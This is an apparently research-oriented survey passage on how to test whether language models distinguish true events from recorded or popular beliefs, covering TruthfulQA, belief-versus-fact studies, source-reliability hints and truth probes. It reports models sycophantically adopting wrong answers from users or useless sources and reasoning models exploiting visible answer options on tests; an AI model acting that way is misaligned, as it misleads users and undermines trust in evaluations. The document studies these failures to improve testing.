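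The experimenter should also train a model on the distances alone. If it can't work out the currency without the guidebooks, the other models could be answering "euro" because the inference is too difficult. The experiment should use many invented towns and swap the true and false countries between them, so that a preference for the more famous country cancels out. There is some reason to expect a finetuned model to answer "euro", since in the results with marked documents, even an explicit notice that a plausible claim was false did little to weaken it.

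## Prompts on which the truth and the common belief differ

Ordinary text contains many cases where the truth and the common belief differ, because people go on repeating misconceptions long after someone has disproved them. One example is the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A tester can ask the model separately what is true and what people say about such cases. This works on any existing model, without planting documents or training anything. The main weakness is that the training data usually contain the correction too, so a model can give the true answer by repeating a different record.

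### One fact in four wordings

Suppose a tester gives a model four prompts about cracking knuckles. The first asks what really happens to people who crack them a lot, and the true answer is nothing in particular. The second asks what most people say happens. The third quotes an invented leaflet that warns of a weak grip, and asks what the leaflet says. The fourth is an unfinished sentence for the model to continue, "Cracking your knuckles a lot leads to".

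A record-only predictor could respond in at least two ways. It could ignore the wording and always give the most common answer, or it could give a correction because it has learned that one often follows the word "really".

| Prompt | Record-only, ignoring the wording | Record-only, using the wording | Event-and-channel | Event-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What really happens? | Arthritis | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
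| What do most people say? | Arthritis | Arthritis | Arthritis | Nothing |
| What does the leaflet say? | Arthritis | Weak grip | Weak grip | Nothing |
| Sentence to continue | Arthritis | Arthritis | Arthritis | Nothing |

The four prompts can expose a predictor that always repeats the most common record, or one that reports only events. They cannot distinguish an event-and-channel predictor from a record-only predictor that uses the prompts' wording. The tester also needs a survey to check answers about what most people say.

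A base model's answer probabilities give a finer score than its single most likely answer. For each wording w, the tester computes

L(w) = ln(P(unpopular answer | w) / P(popular answer | w)).

Suppose the model gives "nothing" 60% and "arthritis" 15% when asked what really happens, so that L = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. When asked what most people say, it gives "nothing" 8% and "arthritis" 72%, so L = ln(1/9) ≈ −2.20. The difference, 3.58, measures how far the wording moves the model from the popular answer to the true one. Subtracting also removes much of the effect of an answer's length or style, since the same two answers appear in both terms.

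A control is to repeat the calculation on a popular belief that is true, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. If the word "really" makes a model less likely to output any popular belief, true or false, the difference will be large here too. If the difference on the control were 2, only 1.58 of the original 3.58 would be evidence that the model distinguishes true popular beliefs from false ones.

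### TruthfulQA and the larger models that did worse

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known set of misconception questions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, and gives a source for each true answer. It tests for *imitative falsehoods*, which are false answers that are likely under the model's training data. Such an answer has a low loss, as does the entry of 22 in the faulty weather station's log.

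They began with questions that some people would answer wrongly and dropped those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without testing them on the model.

An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as true. The researchers therefore also counted answers that were both true and informative. One person, with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question, gave true answers to 94% of 250 sampled questions, and true and informative answers to 87%.

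The largest GPT-3 model gave true answers to only 20% of the questions with the standard prompt. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised this to 58%, and a prompt that discouraged truthfulness lowered it to 12.5%. But the encouraging prompt raised the share of answers that were both true and informative only from 18% to 21%, so most of the gain came from answers that avoided the question.

The result that drew most attention was that larger models did worse:

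| GPT-3 parameters | True answers | True and informative answers | Average truth score on the 380 untested questions (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 0.378 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 0.316 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 0.258 |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 0.284 |

The share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall in the same way. Small models were often scored as truthful for answers that said nothing useful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

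Evasive answers can't explain the whole decline, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where the score is the probability given to the true reference answers divided by the probability given to all the reference answers. The choice of questions can't explain it either. GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models, wasn't used to choose them, yet the share of its answers that were true fell from 44% at 125 million parameters to 27% at 6 billion.

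This decline does not favour either kind of predictor. Record-only predictors would produce it if they learn popular answers better as they grow, but a larger event-and-channel predictor would also become better at forecasting what people write after such questions.

### Later scores and leaks in the answers

Larger models no longer do worse. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a post by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that scores seem to rise with size even among base models. The strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, was probably close to human performance, although they had no human score for the new version. Stronger models have appeared since, so the questions probably no longer separate the best ones well. Some of the remaining errors may also be in the answer key. In the original study, an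 outside checker disagreed with 7 of 100 reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspected that the checker had made some of the mistakes.

The creators wrote the new version because many testers had been showing models all the answer options at once. If three of four options say in different words that knuckle-cracking damages the joints, a model can infer that the fourth is correct, since only one option can be. The new version offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old one, which suggests that they had not relied much on comparing the options. Later models may do so more. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 sets of questions, with and without visible options, and found that models trained to reason were especially good at using the options. A UK government test suite updated in February 2026 still presents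 *TruthfulQA* with several options side by side.

The two-option version has its own flaw, which is that an answer's wording can help reveal whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as their length and their number of negative and hedging words. Without the questions, it correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Negative words mattered most, because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often "no".

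That figure is higher than the best model score on one public leaderboard in May 2026, which was 66.9% for Granite 3.3 8B Instruct. The comparison is loose, since the classifier judged single answers without a question. The leaderboard is probably also missing the strongest models, since such a small one is at the top. Namjoo and colleagues cite another test in which a language model that saw only the answer options scored 83%. A model can recognise "knuckle-cracking causes arthritis" as false without reading the question, so this result is less worrying than it sounds.

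The researchers removed the most revealing of the 790 pairs, and the classifier scored 52.2% on the remaining 476. They also wrote 131 new pairs with the style reversed, so that the false answers contained the negations and hedges. A classifier that used the internal activity of the small model Llama-3.2-3B got 26.7% of these new pairs right after training on the full set and 45.0% after training on the cleaned set. It had apparently learned the style of the original answers as well as, or instead of, their truth.

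In the four-wording design, a general preference for answers with "no" cancels out because it raises L in both wordings, but a preference that appears only after the word "really" does not cancel out. The tester should therefore include misconceptions that deny something true. For example, *TruthfulQA* includes a question about whether there is gravity on the International Space Station, and the true answer is yes.

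### Telling a belief from a fact

TruthfulQA has no questions about what people believe. In a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Suzgun, Gur, Bianchi and colleagues tested language models on both beliefs and facts. According to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), they put 13,000 questions to 24 models. Newer models, starting with GPT-4o in May 2024, were right about 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones, while older models were right about 84.8% and 71.5%.

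In another task, the user states a belief and asks the model to confirm that the user holds it. The newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and the older models were 38.6% less likely. They tended to correct the user instead. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that", the newer models' accuracy fell by 1.6% and the older models' by 15.5%.

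These errors are the opposite of repeating a popular falsehood. A model that answers "no" because the claim is false gives the same answer as an event-only predictor, but it may do so because it misread the question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten open post-trained models. Using 500 true and 500 false statements from the earlier study, they asked whether the user held the stated belief, to which the correct answer was always yes.

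Accuracy was 28 percentage points lower on false statements than on true ones when the verb was "believe", and 50 points lower when it was "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher on false statements. Users who said they were 100% confident of a false statement also received more wrong answers than those who said they were 80% confident or less.

The researchers then added an instruction about checking facts. For four verbs of belief, including "think" and "suppose", the average accuracy on false statements changed as follows:

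| Instruction | Accuracy on false statements |
|---|---|
| Must check the facts | 37.2% |
| None | 48.3% |
| May check the facts | 56.8% |
| Must not check the facts | 80.7% |

So the models could often report the belief but answered a different question by default. An intervention on Llama 3.1 8B also suggests this. When Nguyen and Salim reduced the model's attention to the claim, its accuracy in confirming false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy in judging whether the same kind of claim was true fell only from 83% to 80%. The effect was small, mixed or absent in the other nine models.

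Both studies test the model on the truth of a statement and on a belief about it, as in the four-wording design. But the prompt states the belief, so the model only has to read it, as with the leaflet. A model that passes may still be unable to predict what most people think about knuckles. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did ask models to predict other respondents' answers as well as give their own, but the other respondents were also models.

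*Illusions of Confidence* (2026) uses a design that reverses the leaflet prompt. It shows a model a false consensus among other respondents, or a misleading authority, and then asks for the fact. A tester could likewise quote the leaflet and then ask what really happens, to see whether the model can report the warning of a weak grip without adopting it.

### A popular record and an expert record

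A model may pass every part of the knuckle test without tracking any facts about joints, because the correction is also in print. TruthfulQA's source for the true answer about knuckles is Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions. For a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack, it cites a Cleveland Clinic page whose title is nearly the same question. The test may therefore compare a popular record with an expert one, and a question that begins "Is it true that" may simply prompt the model to reproduce the expert record.

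This objection also applies to the probability score. Suppose that in the training data, corrections outnumber the misconception four to one after "what really happens", and the misconception outnumbers corrections nine to one after "most people say". A record-only predictor that copies these proportions gets exactly the 3.58 calculated earlier. More questions of the same kind would not help, because the same explanation would fit them all.

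One reply is to choose misconceptions that are rarely corrected. If 10,000 pages repeat the mistake and ten technical documents correct it, a predictor that follows frequency will give the popular answer. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022) cites an experiment by Kassner and colleagues that supports this expectation. They trained a model on an artificial corpus and found that its beliefs came mainly from memorisation and depended strongly on how often each fact appeared. A correct answer would therefore be stronger evidence that the predictor tracks events. But if the rare documents are written as answers to the same question, the question's wording could still lead the predictor to repeat them. The tester should prefer corrections that appear in other forms, such as a column in a table.

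*Recent corrections* are also useful because the model is less likely to have copied them. When researchers overturn a belief shortly before a model's knowledge cutoff, most of the training data still contain the old answer, and few popular articles have explained the mistake. If the correction comes after the cutoff, the model cannot have copied it, and the beliefs of past eras supply many more such cases. Whether the corrections are rare or recent, the training data must also contain evidence for the truth, as with the misdated bridge.

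The tester must also exclude facts that have merely changed, such as the name of a prime minister, because the old record was correct when written. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which tests truthfulness in languages other than English, found that models handled universal knowledge better than questions that depend on time or context. A low score on recent corrections could partly reflect a general difficulty with such questions.

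The most convincing reply is to test the model on truths that it must compute. One example is whether Musselburgh or Gloucester lies further west. Many people would probably say Gloucester, because it is in the west of England and Musselburgh is near the east coast of Scotland. But Musselburgh is further west, at about 3.1° west compared with about 2.2° for Gloucester. Many texts give the position of each place, but few if any compare the two, so the model probably can't copy either the popular answer or the expert one. A tester can produce thousands of such pairs from a map, survey people on some of them, and use pairs on which intuition is right as controls.

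Reasoning problems work similarly. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) describes an older experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. One such argument is that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The paper reports similar content effects in language models. If the arguments are newly written, a model cannot look up a correction and has to work out whether the conclusion follows.

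If a model computes its answer, it did not just repeat an expert's statement of that answer. It could still be a record-only predictor, since such a predictor could subtract one published longitude from another without estimating where the towns are. The evidence that the model estimates locations is stronger if it has to combine several kinds of clue from separate sources, as with the distances and guidebooks for the invented town of Ardovan.

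### Why each stage of training needs its own test

Post-training can change a network's answers without changing what it has learned about knuckles. A base model's answer depends on what kind of document the prompt resembles, which is probably why GPT-3's share of true answers ranged from 12.5% to 58% when only the prompt changed.

Post-training can make a model treat almost every prompt as a request for the truth. The appendix to *TruthfulQA* describes an early example, a model that Anthropic trained to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. This model's scores rose with size at the largest sizes. Without that training, its scores fell as size increased, as GPT-3's did. In a 2025 post, the benchmark's creators also report that base models score well below chat models with similar general ability. They attribute much of the difference to a more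 truthful orientation, which changes how a model answers but not necessarily what it knows.

Nguyen and Salim's results show the problem this change causes for the four-wording test. When asked what most people say, a post-trained model may give the true answer because it corrects the belief instead of reporting it. A tester could then mistake the model for an event-only predictor. Testers can reduce this risk by asking about other people's beliefs and telling the model not to fact-check them. With a base model, it is better to vary the surrounding document, for example by placing the same unfinished sentence in a medical reference work and in a forum post.

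Scoring also differs because many post-trained models write out their reasoning first, so the probability of the final answer depends on reasoning that changes from run to run. The tester can estimate that probability by repeating the question. If 16 of 20 runs end in "nothing" and 4 in "arthritis", L is again about 1.39, with a standard error of about 0.56. Questions with no visible options are safer here because such models use the options so well.

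Testing a model on the same items before and after post-training can show what post-training changed. If it mainly changed which question the model answers, the base model should give nearly the same answers as the post-trained model when its prompt looks like a medical reference work. If the post-trained model does better only on truths that can be computed, such as the positions of Musselburgh and Gloucester, it has more likely learned to work through the steps before answering.

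## Telling the model how reliable the recording channel is

A question about cracking knuckles doesn't tell the model which records to doubt. A tester can instead describe the fault in the prompt, such as by saying that a source is right 70% of the time or that a thermometer reads 2 °C too high. The tester can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the ideal answer and measure how far the model departs from it. Most published tests of this kind include only questions about what is true. To find out whether a model distinguishes the event from its record, the tester must also ask what the record will show.

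### How far a hint should move an answer

Suppose a question has four options and a source picks option C. The source is right with probability r, and when it is wrong it picks one of the three wrong options at random. If C is true, the source picks it with probability r. If some other option is true, it picks C with probability (1 − r)/3. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of C by

r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r / (1 − r),

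which adds ln(3r/(1 − r)) to the log-odds of C.

At r = 25% the ratio is 1 and the shift is zero. A source that is right a quarter of the time on four-option questions does no better than guessing, so its choice should not change the model's probabilities. At r = 70% the ratio is 7 and the shift is 1.95. A model that starts with 25% on each option has odds of 1 to 3 on C, which become 7 to 3, or 70%. If it starts with 5% on C, that probability should rise to 27%. Below r = 25% the shift is negative, and a source that is never right rules out C.

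The shift depends on r but not on the starting probability, so a tester can average it over many questions. With K options, the 3 becomes K − 1, and a source carries no information when its accuracy is 1/K.

This benchmark applies to random errors. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is right 0% of the time, yet anyone who knows the fault can recover the temperature exactly. For a systematic error, the prompt has to state the rule the error follows, because the model can't correct the readings from a percentage alone.

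### Stated percentages

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* applies the benchmark to Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, two small post-trained models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For each model, the researchers took 200 pairs of a question and one of its options from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They told the model that a predictor had chosen this option, how accurate the predictor was, and that when it was wrong, it picked evenly among the wrong options. They tested nine stated accuracies for each pair, keeping the option the same. They ran each prompt 200 times and used the share of runs ending in the option as its probability. Without a hint, that share averaged 49% in both models.

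| Stated accuracy | Benchmark shift in log-odds | Qwen's shift | Gemma's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 1% | −3.50 | 2.83 | 1.68 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 1.95 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

Both models moved towards the predictor's choice at every stated accuracy. When the prompt described a predictor that was only guessing, Qwen chose that option in 85% of runs and Gemma in 72%. Qwen's shift at a stated accuracy of 95% happens to match the benchmark, so a test using only that accuracy could be misleading.

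Comparing two stated accuracies removes the effect of simply mentioning an option. Raising the accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the log-odds. It added 1.46 in Qwen, about a quarter of the right amount, and 0.40 in Gemma, about a fifteenth.

It is fairer here to compare the model with the benchmark's sign than with its exact size, because the share of runs that end in an answer may not equal the model's confidence in that answer. A reasoner that had no initial preference and always gave the most likely option would follow a source with 70% accuracy every time, rather than 70% of the time. But it would have no reason to move towards the answer given by a source that guesses, let alone one that is always wrong.

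Both models can lower an option's probability in response to a hint. On a larger set of 800 pairs, an option's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma when the researchers wrote that a professor thought it was *not* the answer. A predictor that is never right gives even stronger evidence against its choice, but the model has to infer this from the percentage. The negated hint directly names the option to avoid, much as a warning that a plaque is false rules out its date of 1894.

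Verbal descriptions of a bad source weakened the effect of hints more than low percentages did, but did not eliminate it. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the hinted option's log-odds by 0.44 in both models, compared with 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma for a hint from the user's dog. When the hint appeared in a web page excerpt, a warning not to rely on the excerpt reduced the shift by one to two units, to between about 1 and 2.

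A further experiment suggests how training could produce this behaviour. The researchers gave a small transformer hints from two sources, one right about 47.5% of the time and the other uninformative, and rewarded it equally for choosing either source's answer. The network began to follow the uninformative source too, though less than the better one. This shows that rewarding a model for following hints can have such an effect, but not that the developers of Qwen and Gemma used such rewards.

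Much larger models also respond to stated accuracy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) on questions that each model had already answered correctly. The prompt added a claim that a plausible wrong option was correct, and described the claim's source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose.

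This result is compatible with the failure of the small models, whose shifts also rise between 25% and 95%. Their clearest error is that they respond to a useless source at all, which the three percentages do not test. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam collection with up to ten options per question, where even 20% accuracy beats guessing. If a source with 20% accuracy spread its errors evenly over nine wrong options, its choice of an option should add ln(9 × 0.2/0.8), or 0.81, to that option's log-odds. To compare the frontier models with the benchmark, a tester would need to include accuracies of 10% and 0% and tell the model how the errors are distributed.

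A model can also resist bad sources by rarely changing its answer. Shapira and colleagues compared suggestions from a user with the same suggestions from a credible source, such as a textbook. Half of the suggestions were correct and would have improved the model's answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the credible source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 was harder to mislead, but it distinguished less between the two sources. Replacing the user with the credible source added roughly 0.3 to the log-odds of adoption in Opus 5 and 2.6 in Sonnet 5. The difference in adoption between sources matters more than the average rate of resistance when testing whether a model uses information about the channel.

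The two kinds of updating also seem to share parts of the network. In two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers zeroed 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users' mistakes. Agreement fell and scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Making a model less ready to agree with its users may therefore also make it less responsive to good evidence.

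### Sources whose reliability the prompt leaves out

A prompt can also name a source without stating its reliability, leaving the model to estimate it. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) did this with 132 real news outlets and 13 models. They asked questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984, then told the model that an outlet had given a certain figure and asked again. The figure was either correct or a third, half, double or triple the correct value.

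Over nearly 670,000 trials, the researchers measured the rank correlation between an outlet's reliability and the size of the model's revision. The correlation would be 1 if more reliable outlets always caused larger revisions, and 0 if reliability made no difference. It ranged from 0.019 to 0.06 across the 13 models. Across all models, an outlet's popularity correlated slightly more strongly with the size of the revision (0.07) than its reliability did (0.03).

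The correlation may understate the models' sensitivity, since revisions to figures in the billions are larger than revisions to percentages, whichever outlet prompts them. Another measure avoids this problem by comparing outlets that gave the same figure for the same question. The more reliable outlet caused the larger revision in 51–52% of comparisons, counting each tie as half. The models kept their original answer in about 48% of trials, so there were probably many ties. But even if half of the comparisons were ties, the more reliable outlet would have caused the larger revision in only 52–54% of the others.

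The reliability scores come from a composite of published ratings of news sites. A site's record on news may be a poor guide to its accuracy on school statistics, so a careful reader might also give the score limited weight. Ashkinaze and colleagues paired outlets with true and false figures independently of the outlets' ratings. This keeps the two effects separate, but it also means a model with perfect source discernment would not have given more accurate answers.

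Some prompts helped. One that told the model to rate the outlet from 0 to 1 and then revise its answer more for a reliable source raised the correlation to 0.089. The models' ratings correlated moderately with the published scores (0.41), and their revisions followed their own ratings fairly well (0.46). So the models had some information about the outlets but applied it only in part. The 0.46 may be too high, because the models saw the claim before they rated the outlet and could have given a low rating to an outlet whose claim looked wrong.

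Another prompt, which set out the steps of Bayesian updating, also made the models more sensitive to reliability, but it made them revise too much and give up more correct answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning mainly helped them favour claims that were closer to the truth than their first answer. Models may need such help partly because of the missing source labels discussed in *The SMeL Test*.

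Source effects are much clearer when a model has no other basis for choosing an answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open post-trained models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The two tables disagreed on one detail, and each was attributed to an invented source. The study measured how much the source names changed the probability of each answer. All the models had a consistent order of preference, and 11 of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Nothing in the prompts indicated which sources were accurate, so these preferences for kinds of source don't show that the models can judge reliability.

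Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one, even though copies add no evidence. Schuster and colleagues used additional training to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

They also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without giving them a conflict to resolve. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was stronger than the one in the models' answers, and in 38 it pointed the opposite way. As with the news outlets, a model's rating of a source is only a rough guide to how it uses that source.

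### Model size or the form of the prompt

These studies differ on how much the source matters. Attribution has a clear effect on disputes about invented people and on the frontier models' exam answers, but almost none on questions about Angolan schools. Model size explains little of this difference. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored 0.02–0.03 higher than their smaller versions on sensitivity to outlet reliability, but GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5 mini and worse than GPT-4o. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* range from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and nearly all had the same order of preference. Only the response to stated percentages might depend on size, since none of these studies gave the frontier models a source that was guessing.

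A more likely explanation is the contrast between the sources, since a government agency and an anonymous social media account differ more obviously than two news websites. The model also has no earlier answer to use when the person is invented. No experiment here varies these factors one at a time, so this remains a guess.

Small changes in how the claim reaches the model do not seem to matter much. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspected their models might be discounting hearsay, so they told GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that a web search had verified the outlet's statement, or presented the statement as a search result. Neither change made a statistically significant difference.

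However, the form of the evidence can matter a great deal. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed nine open models the results of coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails. Both forms contain the same evidence about the coin. The study then added new tosses and worked out how many of them carried as much weight with the model as the earlier evidence.

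Suppose 64 earlier tosses were 75% heads and 16 new ones are 25% heads. A model's estimate will fall from 75% to about 65% if it weights every toss equally, to 43% if it treats the earlier evidence as worth only nine tosses, and to 70% if it treats it as worth 151. The models tested treated a list of the 64 tosses as worth between 20 and 53 tosses, and a count of the same tosses as worth between 9 and 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. But when the models first wrote down the counts in a reasoning step, they treated the 64 tosses as worth 58–67, whether they were given as a list or a count.

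Both the coin experiment and the news-outlet experiment found that models did better after writing down the relevant quantity, such as a count or a reliability rating. General reasoning is not enough, since Qwen and Gemma reasoned before every answer and still followed a predictor that was only guessing. A tester could ask them to calculate 3r/(1 − r) before answering. If the shift at 25% then disappeared, that would suggest the models had originally failed to do the calculation. If it remained, the models would be following the hint despite knowing how informative it was.

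### Asking for the record as well as the event

Almost all of these experiments vary the evidence and then test the model on the event. The model has to choose the correct exam answer, estimate a true figure or settle a disputed detail, but it never has to predict what the source will report next. A model could pass by learning to discount certain sources, without representing how events become records.

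The coin experiment comes closest to eliciting both a forecast of the next record and an estimate of the event. Li, Wu and colleagues had the models continue the list of tosses and, separately, estimate the coin's tendency to land heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the continuation followed a list of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean that it followed the list fully, but it followed a stated probability with a slope of only 0.01. In the three smallest models, the estimate followed stated information more closely, with slopes mostly between 0.5 and 1, than it followed the list, with slopes of 0.02–0.32. A model's two answers can thus depend on different parts of the prompt. But every toss was recorded correctly, so the two answers should have been the same.

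A *crossed design* would add a recording fault. The tester combines two descriptions of the weather station's thermometer with two questions to make four prompts, all with the same evidence about the temperature.

- **Description with a fault:** "The station's thermometer reads 2 °C too high."
- **Description without a fault:** "The station's thermometer is accurate."
- **Evidence:** "At noon, an accurate thermometer in the garden next door showed 20 °C."
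- **Question about the record:** "What did the station's log show for noon?"
- **Question about the event:** "What was the air temperature at noon?"

The expected answers, in degrees, depend on what the model does with the description:

| Description | Question | Uses the fault correctly | Ignores the fault | Always adds the fault | Always subtracts the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Log | 22 | 20 | 22 | 18 |
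| Fault | Air temperature | 20 | 20 | 22 | 18 |
| No fault | Log | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| No fault | Air temperature | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A model that ignores the fault gets three of the four prompts right, and so does one that adds two degrees whenever the prompt mentions a fault. The average score would hide these failures, so the relevant result is whether the fault changes the model's answer about the log but not its answer about the air.

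With a model's answer probabilities, the tester can measure this more finely. For each prompt, let L = ln(P(22)/P(20)), the log-odds of 22 against 20. The score is

(L for log − L for air, with the fault) − (L for log − L for air, without it).

Suppose the model gives 22 and 20 the following probabilities:

| Description | Question | P(22) | P(20) | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Log | 80% | 10% | 2.08 |
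| Fault | Air temperature | 20% | 70% | −1.25 |
| No fault | Log | 10% | 80% | −2.08 |
| No fault | Air temperature | 5% | 85% | −2.83 |

The difference between the answers to the two questions is 3.33 with the fault and 0.75 without it, so the score is 2.58. Subtracting cancels out any general tendency to give higher numbers for logs or whenever a thermometer is faulty.

The same cross works for random errors. A tester could use the predictor from *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* but hide its choice, then ask which option is correct and which option the predictor will choose. If the model gives option C a probability p of being correct, it should forecast that the predictor will choose C with probability

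rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)/3.

With p = 85% and r = 70%, this is 61%. At r = 25% the predictor is guessing, so this is 25% for every option, whatever probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A model that still gives 85% for the guessing predictor's choice is forecasting the event instead of its record. This question also avoids the effect of a visible hint, which was strong in Qwen and Gemma.

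None of the five studies above runs either version of the cross. Running one would require only prompts and an existing model.

The four thermometer prompts are probably too easy for the best current models, which can add 2 to 20. Replacing the garden thermometer with indirect evidence could make them harder. The prompt might say that the puddles around the station had just begun to freeze, and ask whether the log read above or below 1 °C. With the fault, the log should read about 2 °C, although the air was close to zero.

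A tester can also state a fault that conflicts with the pattern of earlier records. The prompt could list ten days on which the log and the garden thermometer agreed, then say that someone dropped the station's thermometer and it now reads two degrees too high. On the eleventh day the garden thermometer shows 20 °C. A model will complete the log with 20 if it only continues the pattern, and with 22 if it uses the note. Llama's results with the coin suggest that a model might complete the log with 20 and yet explain the fault correctly when asked. The tester should therefore use both unfinished logs and direct questions, especially when comparing a base model with its post-trained version.

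Each question also needs several wordings. In the coin experiment, the effect of a stated probability differed greatly between two questions with the same correct answer. Under one wording, new tosses did not change the model's answer at all, and under the other, the stated probability influenced the answer as much as 54 tosses did.

A better control prompt would describe a two-degree fault at a different station instead of calling the thermometer accurate. The two prompts then have nearly the same words, so the tester can detect a model that reacts to any mention of a fault. Half of the faults should make the reading too low, and their sizes should vary, so that the model cannot rely on a familiar correction.

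### A described channel and a learned one

Passing all these versions shows that a model can use a description of a recording channel, but not that it has modelled the channels behind its own training data. The prompt supplies the fault's size and direction, which the model would have had to work out during training from the station's log and other evidence. School exercises and instrument manuals contain many examples of correcting a reading for a known fault, so a record-only predictor could learn the procedure from them without estimating the errors in any real log.

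A model can have one of these two abilities without the other. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents marked as false. The models could use the notices when asked about the documents, but mostly failed to apply them to plausible claims while learning. Failure in the crossed design is equally hard to interpret. A model might have learned from many sources that a certain river gauge reads too high, and still make mistakes with an invented thermometer because it follows whatever number appears in the prompt.

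A closer test would name a real channel with a known error without describing the error, so the model would have to supply its size and direction. For example, people tend to overstate their height in surveys. A tester could ask for the average height that men in a certain region report, and for the average when a nurse measures them. Published studies compare reported and measured heights for some groups, so the tester should choose a group for which the comparison appeared only after the model's knowledge cutoff. The cross still applies, so if the prompt adds that the survey staff measured everyone, the difference between the two answers should disappear.

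## Reading truth from a model's internal activity

A model that correctly predicts the height men report in a survey may also hold an estimate of the height a nurse would measure. A single answer cannot show this, but the model's internal activity might. Researchers look for such estimates with a *truth probe*, a linear probe fitted to separate true statements from false ones. Truth probes work well on plain facts, but the record almost always agrees with the event in those cases.

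### How to build a truth probe

The researcher starts with statements labelled true or false. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran each sentence through a model and saved the internal activity at one layer, at the position of the final full stop, because the model has processed the whole sentence by then. In Llama 3.1 8B, this activity is a list of 4,096 numbers.

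The next step is to fit a direction, which is a list of 4,096 weights. The simplest method is the *difference of means*:

w = μ(true) − μ(false),

where μ(true) is the average activity over the true statements and μ(false) is the average over the false ones. The score of a new statement with activity h is w · h, the sum of each number multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a layer's activity consisted of two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, −1). A new statement with activity (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4. The midpoint of the two averages, (2, 1.5), scores only 2.5, so the probe classifies the new statement as true.

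Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression instead, which adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss on the labels. It gives a probability:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (h − μ))),

where μ is the average activity over all the training statements.

The researcher then tests the probe on new statements, first on the same topic and then on others. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for one that guesses, and 0 for one that ranks everything backwards. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe at layer 25 of 32 using only sums such as 37 + 15 = 52. Its average AUROC on statements about cities was 0.96.

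A probe might also find a pattern in any large network, even an untrained one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving Llama 3.1 8B random weights and fitting four kinds of probe to statements about animals. The AUROCs were 0.50–0.58, compared with 1.0 for the pretrained weights. The pattern therefore comes from pretraining. But pretraining uses records, so this result doesn't show whether the pattern tracks events or their records.

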